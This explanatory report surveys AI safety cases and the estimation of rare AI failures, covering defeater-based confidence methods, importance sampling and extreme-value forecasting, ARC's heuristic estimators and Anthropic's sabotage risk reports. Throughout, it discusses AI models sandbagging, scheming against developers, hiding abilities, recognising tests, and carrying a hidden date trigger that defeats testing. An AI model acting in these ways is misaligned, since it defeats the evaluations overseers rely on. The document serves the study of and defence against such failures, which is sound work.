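- Claim: deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Subclaim: the model gives attackers no significant help with known kinds of attack.
    - Subclaim: it cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. (Other subclaims cover other attackers, methods and targets.)
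      - Evidence: in tests of these skills, the model scored no higher than an apprentice.
      - Subclaim: the testers brought out the model's full ability.
  - Subclaim: the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack.
    - Evidence: the developer's plans for monitoring, for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline.

Each step down the first branch replaces a broad claim with one that is easier to check. Nobody can test every combination of attacker, method and target, so Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest attacks. They reason that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that models find the same things hard as people do, but a model could fail at a simple task and still succeed at one that few people can do.

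The developer then replaces real attacks with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. These are easy to score, because the model either finds the string or doesn't. The pass mark is harder to set, because testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do without AI, and volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real criminals. The template's wording also leaves a small gap, since a model that exactly matched an apprentice would pass even though it could bring a non-expert to that level. A developer under commercial pressure might also pick exercises that its model does badly on.

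Finally, the score has to reflect what the model can do. Poor prompts or missing tools can hide an ability, so testers should keep improving the prompts, adding tools and fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples) until more effort brings little gain. A hostile state might still do better than the testers by using a private collection of software flaws. A model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). The 2024 paper considered the models of that time very unlikely to be capable of this, and relied mainly on fine-tuning to expose it.

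The branch on new kinds of attack relies on a promise instead of tests, because nobody can test a model on an attack that nobody has thought of. The developer promises to watch for such attacks and respond quickly. This is a claim about the developer's behaviour, so even in 2024 part of the case was not really an inability argument. The promise also offers little protection if anyone can download the model, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

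The template lists eight defeaters, including the secrecy around some attack methods and the commercial incentive not to shut a model down, and leaves developers to address them. It also treats every claim as either true or false. The paper acknowledges this as a weakness and suggests that later researchers attach probabilities to the claims.

### Doubts as part of the argument

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a 2025 paper also led by Steve Barrett, took up the suggestion. It applied Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers check the positive argument, search for defeaters, and then decide whether they can accept the remaining doubts.

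The method allows only five kinds of step in the positive argument, such as splitting a claim into parts or replacing it with something measurable. Most steps carry a side-claim, which states what else must be true for the conclusion to follow. The 2025 team gave the invented example of a claim that a developer would detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. Monitoring would detect the attack within one day, the developer would revise its safety case within the next five days, and it would switch the model off within one more day. The total is seven days only if each stage starts as soon as the last one ends. The side-claim states this condition, so critics can challenge it directly.

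Reviewers draw each defeater as a separate box that points at whatever it challenges. Two defeaters challenge the seven-day claim. One is that past attacks have gone undetected for weeks, which rebuts the promise to detect everything within a day. The other is that executives under commercial pressure might ignore the shutdown plan. This undercuts the evidence from a successful drill, because a drill involves no financial loss.

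Until somebody resolves a defeater, the claim it threatens counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The developer can refute the defeater with a further argument, or accept it and change the system or the safety case. Either way, Bloomfield and Rushby want the defeater to stay on record so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.

Their approach borrows from eliminative argumentation, which Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein based on an idea Francis Bacon published in 1620. People gain confidence in a theory or a safety claim by ruling out reasons it might be false. But a count of eliminated doubts would be easy to inflate with trivial variations, so Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to judge how good the search for doubts was, as they do with a search for hazards.

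The 2025 team left open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. The answer probably depends on whether reviewers had already allowed for problems they might have missed. Reviewers who chose 90% because they expected to have missed something can reasonably become more confident after a thorough search. If they had made no such allowance, refuting a new doubt only restores their earlier confidence.

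Some doubts still remain. For example, a system designed to survive two faults could experience a third. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these doubts by risk. The developer must remove or reduce significant doubts and keep track of minor ones, since many minor doubts could add up. Negligible doubts matter little even together.

The 2025 team found this hard to apply to new kinds of cyberattack. If monitoring might miss such an attack, someone has to estimate how likely and how harmful the missed attacks would be, but the developer was relying on monitoring because nobody could foresee those attacks.

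The team also wanted different people to write the case and to attack it. The search for defeaters would start with the writers, then move to colleagues who had not worked on the case, and finally to outsiders. Writers and critics are biased in opposite directions, like opposing lawyers. The team cites a missile defence system whose outside reviewers discovered that it could launch a missile inadvertently.

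### Multiplying confidence and adding up doubts

Suppose that a claim depends on three subclaims, all of which must be true, and that reviewers put their confidence in them at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.99. If the subclaims are independent, confidence in the claim is their product:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.846

The other method in Assurance 2.0 adds up the doubts and subtracts them from 1:

1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.01) = 0.84

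The second figure is a lower limit however the subclaims depend on each other, because the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false. The 2025 paper lists independence as an assumption of both methods, but only multiplication requires it. The upper limit is 0.90, the confidence in the weakest subclaim, and it is reached if the others can be false only when that one is.

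A single false subclaim is enough to undermine this conclusion, so it is better for subclaims to be false together than separately. Overlap between the doubts therefore helps, unlike the overlap between failures at Sizewell B.

Small doubts add up quickly. The 2025 team gave made-up values to the seven parts of the shutdown argument:

| What the developer must do | Confidence, given the evidence | Confidence that the evidence applies |
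|---|---|---|
| Detect every new kind of attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Revise the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Take the model offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Start each stage without delay | 0.8 | (no separate evidence) |

The product of the seven values is 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the lower limit on confidence is zero. To reach 95% confidence in the whole fragment, reviewers would need about 99.3% confidence in each part. The complete safety case is much bigger than this fragment, and 95% would still be low for a dangerous system. Under the conservative reasoning that assessors developed for software like Sizewell's, a 5% doubt would be far larger than any small failure probability.

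Bloomfield and Rushby work through a larger example, in which every claim rests on three subclaims and a side-claim. With four layers there are 256 items at the bottom, and 99% confidence in each gives less than 8% confidence in the top claim. Their formulas also give more thorough arguments lower confidence, because each extra claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby let reviewers raise the result when an argument proceeds by small, well-justified steps, but the 2025 team objects that such adjustments are ad hoc and subjective.

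### A panel of fifty simulated experts

In a real case, reviewers would have to find these values. Some are easy to find because they depend on recorded results, such as whether a model beat an apprentice's score. Others depend on forecasts, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable product within a day.

For forecasts, the 2025 team adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The team had neither the access nor the time to use human experts, so it ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and told each one to play a specialist, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The process ended when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

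The team first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. On this sample, the panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters: its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. It also gave less extreme answers. But calibration alone is a weak test. If 40% of the events happen, a forecaster who answers "40%" to every question is perfectly calibrated, even though those answers don't show which events are more likely.

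The team then asked the panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The other was 19%, for the doubt that a scheming model could hide its abilities even from fine-tuning. If the defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them held would be about 1 in 3,700. But the estimates describe an unfinished template, and the team expected developers to remove or reduce most of the doubts.

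To make the numbers reproducible, the team published its script and ran the procedure ten times. The standard deviation between runs was only 4 to 7 percentage points. This addresses the complaint that human assessors give very different figures for the same evidence, but it does not show that the figures are right. The 50 experts were copies of one program and shared its faults, just as spare copies of reactor software do. It is also suspicious that seven doubts as different as secret attack methods and biased choices of test all came out at around two-thirds, because a panel that could tell strong doubts from weak ones would probably have separated them more.

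The team proposed a formula for choosing which defeater to tackle first:

score = (probability that it holds + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort

With invented values, the doubt about undetected attacks scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38, and the doubt about reluctant executives scores (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85. Starting with undetected attacks is sensible, because refuting that doubt would raise confidence in the shutdown claim from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the other would raise it only to 0.20. But the formula is questionable because it adds the gain in confidence to the doubt's probability. The doubt about undetected attacks would still score 0.75/0.6 = 1.25 if refuting it added no confidence at all. Multiplying the two would avoid this.

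### The case against confidence formulas

Graydon and Holloway, researchers at NASA, had already criticised calculations of this kind in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They knew of "little evidence" that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. They examined 12 proposals, according to slides by Rushby (2017). The proposers had usually offered one example with a plausible answer, and had not tested their techniques by experiment or against past cases. Graydon and Holloway found that some techniques could also give implausible answers.

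Many practitioners are sceptical too. The 2025 team cites interviews that Diemert, Shortt and Weber held with 19 practitioners in 2024. Thirteen viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their formulas avoid many of the problems because reviewers use them only after judging the argument sound, and because the method permits only a few kinds of step. This is a good answer to examples in which a formula gives high confidence to a bad argument, but it does not supply the evidence that Graydon and Holloway found missing. That evidence would have to show that systems with higher calculated confidence turn out to be safer.

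Bloomfield and Rushby also concede that these formulas tend to give confidence figures that are far too low. The formulas would give little confidence in a safety case for a modern aircraft, even though modern aircraft are safe. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend using the numbers mainly to compare versions of an argument and find its weak parts, much as structural engineers use the reliability index β to compare designs.

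The 2025 team agrees, but maintains that producing estimates can still improve a safety case. The shutdown example supports this. Before putting numbers on the claim, the team had to split it into stages, state that no time would pass between them, and ask whether executives would obey the plan. These steps were useful, but they came before the team multiplied the estimates, so the example is a better argument for listing doubts carefully than for calculating a total.

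Another option is to put the probability inside the claim. A developer could claim, for instance, that the chance of cyber damage above a stated sum is below a stated percentage. The argument then has to justify that number directly.

### A target of 1 in 10,000 without a derivation

Barrett and colleagues used a claim of this kind in August 2026, in a trial safety case for RobotCorp, an imaginary company that makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

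The researchers assigned half of this allowance, or 1 in 20,000, to harm involving human malice. They split the rest equally between the agent's mistakes and scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues aims that the company does not share, at 1 in 40,000 each. A scheming agent could do harm through the robots' code or by acting directly on the company's systems. The researchers gave the first route the entire 1 in 40,000 and set no figure for the second, so any allowance for the second would push the total for scheming over its limit.

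The safety case comes with a register of 18 defeaters, each with a status and a severity. The sixteenth, about the top claim, is "No derivation of the numeric target and no confidence assessment". The researchers marked it as open and of moderate severity.

They deserve credit for writing this down, but "moderate" looks too mild. Without a derivation, nobody knows whether 1 in 10,000 is strict enough for robots that could kill someone, so even a perfect argument that the agent met the target would not settle whether to use the agent. Testing also can't directly show that the agent meets the target. By the 3/n rule, RobotCorp would need about 30,000 three-month periods without unacceptable harm, or 7,500 years. The committees that wrote structural codes based their targets on buildings that people already accepted. RobotCorp might similarly start from the risk it already accepts in software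 written by people.

Seventeen of the 18 defeaters were still unresolved when the trial ended, so the researchers changed the imaginary chief executive's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence. The researchers also planned to remove a branch borrowed from Google DeepMind's argument that its model was unable to scheme, because they considered the branch flawed. The register therefore affected the outcome, as the Nimrod's list of open hazards should have done. This was an easier test, though, because an imaginary company has no waiting customers or budget to protect.

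Barrett and colleagues also propose that the decision-maker keep a personal register of what they do not understand, recording whether the decision depends on each gap. A chief executive may not need to know how a test works internally if only its result matters, but has to either resolve a gap that could change the decision or justify relying on someone else's understanding. The researchers devised checks on the decision-maker's understanding, such as defending the safety case without help from AI, but had not yet tried them on anyone.

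### Using language models to find defeaters

Thinking of defeaters takes expertise and imagination, and several groups have asked language models to help. *SmartGSN* (2024), which describes a tool for managing assurance cases, lists three of these groups. *CoDefeater* (2024), by a group that included Usman Gohar and Robyn Lutz of Iowa State University, reports initial results on two systems. The language models found known defeaters as well as feasible ones that nobody had foreseen.

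The unforeseen defeaters are the more valuable result, because a person can check each suggestion and a single good one may expose a serious flaw. Two systems are too few to show how often a model would miss such a flaw, and a long list of weak objections could use up the reviewers' time. Newer models probably do better than those of 2024, but a model's failure to find a defeater is still much weaker evidence than finding one.

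The search is also less independent if the same model helped write the safety case. Barrett and colleagues raise a similar worry about RobotCorp's coding agent. If the agent helps build the tools that check its code, the agent's and the tools' "blind spots align by construction". Barrett and colleagues also warn that AI can produce safety cases that look coherent but that no person understands.

The 2025 team puts automated searches in the first stage of review, when the writers look for weaknesses in their own work. Critics from elsewhere in the company and from outside it would still examine the case afterwards.

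## Estimating failures of a neural network too rare to see in tests

RobotCorp's target of 1 in 10,000 was already too strict for testing to confirm, and a widely used AI model may need a much stricter target. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day. A model that misbehaves once in a billion uses has a 99.9% chance of passing a million tests without a failure, but at a billion uses a day it would misbehave about once a day. Testers would need about 3 billion tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a billion.

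A rare failure can also become common after release. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, warn that inputs that hardly ever came up in training may then turn up often, especially if attackers look for them. Hilton (2025), in the recorded talk *Low probability estimation*, describes the extreme case of a model that checks every document for clues about the date and behaves well until the year is 2032. This model would pass any test that didn't convincingly imitate 2032.

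Researchers have tried three ways of estimating the probability of failures too rare to see in tests. They have made failures artificially common and corrected the estimate for this, extrapolated from the worst cases in a small sample, and reasoned from the network's internal workings without needing to observe a failure.

### Importance sampling and splitting

In importance sampling, testers draw inputs from a distribution q that contains many more failures than the real distribution p. They then give each failure x the weight p(x)/q(x) to undo the distortion:

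P(failure) ≈ (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failures found) / (number of samples)

Suppose one input in a million causes a failure, and testers find a sampling distribution q under which one in ten does, with every failure-causing input made more likely by the same factor. Each failure then has a weight of 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. If 1,000 samples from q produce 100 failures, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million. With ordinary sampling, 1,000 inputs would probably have produced no failures.

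The method depends on a good choice of q. If q concentrates on one kind of failure and almost never produces another, the testers will usually miss the second kind and underestimate the probability of failure.

Splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. Testers score each input by how close it brings the model to failure. They start with, say, 1,000 random inputs, keep the best tenth, and make varied copies of these that score at least as well. Then they repeat the process with the new set. If they reach the failure after nine rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, without a billion runs of the model. Parulekar and Liu (2026) trace splitting to statistical physics and particle simulation in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Structural engineers use a closely related method called subset simulation.

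### ARC's test on small language models

Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety. They needed failures rare enough to be hard to estimate but common enough that they could check their estimates, so they used very small language models, with one, two or four layers. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). As a harmless example of a failure, Wu and Hilton chose one token and asked how often it would get the highest score.

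They fed the models eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, choosing each token independently of the others. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. They picked 256 output tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

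| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Token-by-token importance sampling | Favours input tokens that tend to raise the target's score, treating each position separately |
| Random-walk importance sampling | Changes one input token at a time, which lets it find combinations that matter |
| Recombination | Splits the network's final internal values for each sample into two parts, then pairs every first part with every second part |
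| Bell curve | Fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the best score |

Both kinds of importance sampling beat recombination. Recombination beat the bell curve, which was barely better than giving the same best guess for every token. Token-by-token sampling did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

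Recombination did worse in the comparison, but the idea behind it matters for ARC's later work. It turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, which is valid only if the two parts being recombined are independent. The method ensures only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

The ranking also depends on how one scores the errors. Wu and Hilton used a penalty of

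p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is now the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs only 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinitely much, so they first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Nobody would have those for a real catastrophe.

Parulekar and Liu repeated the test without that adjustment, using a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero, and added a splitting method that searches the network's internal values instead of its input text. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Splitting's estimates were closest to the truth on average, but their errors varied in size, while recombination tended to overestimate. Splitting did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, and recombination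 did best when underestimates were penalized much more.

In a safety case, overestimating the probability of a failure is usually safer than underestimating it. Recombination overestimates on these models, but only because its independence assumption happens to fail in that direction. Splitting has a different defeater, which is that some of the internal values it visits may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a guarantee. The reference values they use to check those estimates are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

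A simple filter could stop a model from producing one known token, so these methods aren't needed for that. Real failures may involve long answers or a series of actions. Angell and colleagues came closer to such failures by estimating how often chat models give a harmful answer to a fixed question. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. When each request in a set of harmful requests was tried once, four of the five models tested gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of them. After 10,000 tries per request, three of the five had given at least one harmful answer to more than half of the requests.

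To estimate these rates, the team altered each model's internal values to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered version, and reweighted the results. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly. The team could check the method only down to rates of roughly 1 in 10,000, because the reference figures came from 10,000 samples. Some of the estimates are far below one in a million, and those rest on the assumption that the altered model fails in the same ways as the original.

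The method also needs access to the model's weights and an automatic judge that recognises harm. Rewording a request without changing its meaning often shifted the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low probability for one wording is weak evidence of a low probability for another.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

A developer with a thousand test queries may want to know how bad the worst of a million will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper led by researchers at Anthropic, estimates this from how quickly the worst results worsen as the sample grows. Each query is scored by its elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than checking one response per query, because two queries that the model refused once may have very different chances of producing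 the behaviour next time.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and storms, suggests a law for how it grows:

−ln Q(n) = C / nᵏ

The constants C and k come from fitting a straight line, on suitable scales, to the ten highest values in the test set. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these chances have exponents of −6 and −4, so the law multiplies the exponent by two-thirds for each tenfold increase in queries. The exponent becomes −2.67 at 10,000 queries and −1.78 at 100,000, giving chances of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A developer who had seen no failures in testing would therefore have reason to expect some with this many queries.

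Jones and colleagues tested the law mainly on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They report a figure of 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a lognormal distribution to all the queries.

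The law did better at predicting how often queries would cross a danger threshold that no test query had crossed. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about six or seven on average, compared with 2,000 or more for the lognormal method. This is the most useful result, because developers most need a warning when every test has passed.

Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, or a keyword within it, which takes little computation. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's chance of getting a harmful answer would exceed one half.

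Jones and colleagues are too optimistic in thinking that forecasts for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, whereas their tests covered a factor of about a thousand, and they fit the line to ten points.

The forecasts also hold only if users send the same kinds of query as the testers did, but attackers adapt their queries. The method would fail completely on a model whose harmful behavior is triggered by the year 2032, because even the ordinary queries most likely to cause a failure would give no information about what the model does after the trigger.

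Angell and colleagues also used their per-query estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries, with good results. But their "deployment" set was only a little over twice the size of the test set. Both sets came from a random split of 25 rewordings of each request, so for most of the unseen queries, the test set probably contained other rewordings of the same requests.

### Estimates that change as arguments come in

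Some probabilities are easy to estimate even when nobody can find an example of the event. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows how to find an input that gives 256 zeros, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero. But if each bit behaves like a fair coin flip, a random input has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of doing so.

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) aim to make this kind of reasoning, which they call defeasible, precise. Their goal is a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which only accepts or rejects proofs, a heuristic estimator always gives an estimate and revises it when someone supplies another argument.

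Alignment Research Center's *Research update* gives the simple example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any of the twenty digits is calculated, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90, since digits average 4.5. Calculating that the first digit is 5 raises the guess to 90.5, and calculating that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits have been calculated, the guess is the exact answer.

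Most useful estimates also need a rule for combining probabilities. The presumption of independence is to multiply the probabilities of two events unless an argument shows that they are related. Take a simplified version of the 2032 model, which misbehaves only when two internal checks both pass, one on the date and one on the president's name. Testers feed it documents with randomly chosen details, and each check passes once in 1,000 times. With no other information, the estimate is

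0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Then someone examines the network and argues that an earlier component sets off both checks at once, and accounts for half of the times that each one passes. This is the problem of common-cause failure that reactor engineers face. The new estimate is

0.0005 + 0.0005 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000.

A further argument might show that another part of the network blocks the bad behaviour in 999 out of 1,000 cases where the shared component is active. The estimate then drops to 0.0000005 + 0.00000025, or about 0.75 in a million.

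In this example, the first argument was correct but moved the estimate much further from the final figure. Christiano and colleagues accept that valid arguments can make an estimate worse, so they don't require each one to improve it. A developer that supplies the arguments for its own safety case could therefore select correct arguments that all push the estimate down.

The estimate's probability also does not measure confidence, because it covers chance variation but not the possibility that someone has overlooked a relationship. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which treating "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent implies, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes. In fact 2 and 3 are the only pair, because one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

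Christiano and colleagues propose six conditions that a good estimator should meet:

- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies the estimate too.
- If an argument proves that a quantity is at least zero, the estimate is at least zero.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
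- Without an argument that two quantities are related, its estimate of their product is the product of its estimates.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all six conditions, though each sounds modest. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later proposed that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors. For example, if its estimate is 90.5 given that the first square-root digit is 5, its expected next estimate should also be 90.5. If the expected next estimate were higher, the present one would be too low. ARC tried to formalize this principle mathematically, but ran into obstacles in two test problems and left the question open.

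### The matching sampling principle

ARC has since set itself a more measurable goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that a "mechanistic" method can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well and with the same amount of computation. A mechanistic method cannot assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour, and must justify its estimates from the system's structure. Hilton's intuition is that sampling is a blind search, so a search guided by knowledge of the structure should do no worse. Someone may first have to point out the structure, for example by giving the method a hint about a hidden trigger.

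ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so its general conjecture is hard to test, but it can test particular cases. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied one such case in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). They used multilayer perceptrons, simple networks whose layers alternate between multiplying by a table of weights and applying a fixed function, with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

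Wu and colleagues' method calculates how each layer changes the mean and spread of the inputs, without running any input through the network. It also tracks a few numbers that describe how far the values depart from a normal distribution. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the number of operations the method needs grows more slowly with the network's width than the number needed for sampling.

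In experiments on networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the team's code still spends most of its time on steps that account for few of those operations.

Wu and colleagues also tested rare events on the four-layer networks. With the computation needed for about 5,700 samples, ordinary sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below 1 in 5,700. The new method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than that. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,700, or about 1 in 57 million.

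This is the best evidence so far that calculation can replace sampling for estimating rare events in a neural network. But it comes from random networks, and training adds structure that the method doesn't account for. Wu and colleagues name trained networks as a key challenge. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the small network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates missed this structure.

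*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's plan, describes how its parts might work together. Developers would record structure as it forms in a model during training and turn those records into advice for a mechanistic estimator. They would add a description of the inputs the model will receive and calculate the probability of a catastrophe. They would then train the model to lower that probability.

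The last step is risky because training could lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's mistakes, without making failures rarer. The plan needs an estimator that stays accurate even when a model is trained to lower its estimates, and ARC has not yet built one for a trained language model.

### Objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, doubts that the whole plan can succeed. One of his objections is that explanations may be too hard to find. For example, a language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and no deeper principle explains why. The model contains an enormous number of such facts, and a search for structure could use all its effort on them and miss a dangerous mechanism.

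The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that an explanation can be any data that improves the estimate, even if it is too long for a person to understand. Watching the network train should also make its structure easier to find than in a finished network, where it may be hidden. These replies address the worry about human understanding better than the worry about the resources required. ARC admits that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

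Another objection is that nobody can write down the distribution of inputs that a real chatbot receives. ARC's experiments used random tokens or normally distributed numbers. The proposed answer is to learn about the inputs from samples but still analyse the model mechanistically. The argument is that training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, whereas the inputs come from the outside world, which nothing has shaped to fool them. For example, if the inputs were normally distributed with an unknown mean, developers could estimate the mean from samples and then use it to calculate the model's average output.

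The distinction is sensible for requests from ordinary people. It is weaker for attackers, who choose their inputs to cause failures, and for AI agents that read text written by other models. ARC has spent little time on the problem so far.

A member of Hilton's audience asked why a probability calculated for one set of inputs should apply to inputs chosen by an attacker. Hilton suggested randomising the details of test documents until at least some would lead the model to treat the year as 2032. The estimator could then find the trigger without anyone writing a perfect forgery. Hilton wasn't sure that this fully answered the question. Matolcsi's harder example is a model whose trigger is the factors of a number that nobody can factorise. A random guess would almost never be right, so the calculated probability could be negligible even though someone might one day publish the factors.

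Finally, the calculation needs an exact definition of harm. Wu and Hilton suggest that another AI model could act as the judge, for instance by reading a program and answering whether it contains bugs. That makes the event precise, but the estimate is then the probability that the judge objects, and a capable model might cause harm that the judge doesn't recognise. Hilton accepts that defining a catastrophe would remain a problem even if ARC solved the estimation problem. ARC favours an AI that defers to what its user would later judge to be good, without manipulating that judgment, but nobody has turned this idea into a formula. ARC calls this the most neglected part of its agenda.

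## Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 to 2026: ratings published, reviewed and corrected

Developers have to decide whether to use and release their models long before anyone can calculate the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates this risk in words such as "low" and "very low". Since October 2025 it has published the arguments behind these ratings and let outside evaluators review some of them. It has also changed some ratings after finding that it had missed something.

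### The pilot report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or reassess the risk. By 2025 Anthropic had promised to write a full argument about misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers would reject) once a model passed a threshold that none had yet reached. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as a rehearsal for that argument. They knew of no other leading developer that had prepared such a document. They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because it described the risk as they saw it and did not argue that the risk met a level set in advance.

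The pilot covered Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when the work began. Anthropic (2025) argued that the model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide what it was doing, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic then considered nine ways in which a model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or planting flaws in code to help later models, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

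The team gave no number because it did not think anyone understood these pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. That is a good reason to omit a figure like 1 in 10,000, but a weaker reason to omit a range, since the experts who contributed to the reactor study NUREG-1150 also disagreed, and their published distributions showed how much.

The report was more precise about what could overturn its conclusion, or what Toulmin would have called its conditions of rebuttal. The conclusion depended on the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and Anthropic's monitoring and security. According to the report, losing much of any one of these could raise the risk substantially. The conclusion also covered Opus 4.1, but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which had shown worrying signs of recognising tests.

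Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the pilot, as did METR, the non-profit evaluator that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Both saw the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and both endorsed the rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues report that the exercise led them to revise their list of threats and to change how Anthropic trains its models so that a model's written reasoning is a better guide to what it is doing.

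METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied largely on material that Anthropic supplied. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

### February 2026: a rating without enough evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February was the first that the company published under a new version of its policy. It covered four kinds of catastrophic risk, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model:

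| Risk | February rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model inside a powerful organisation | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | Very low |
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

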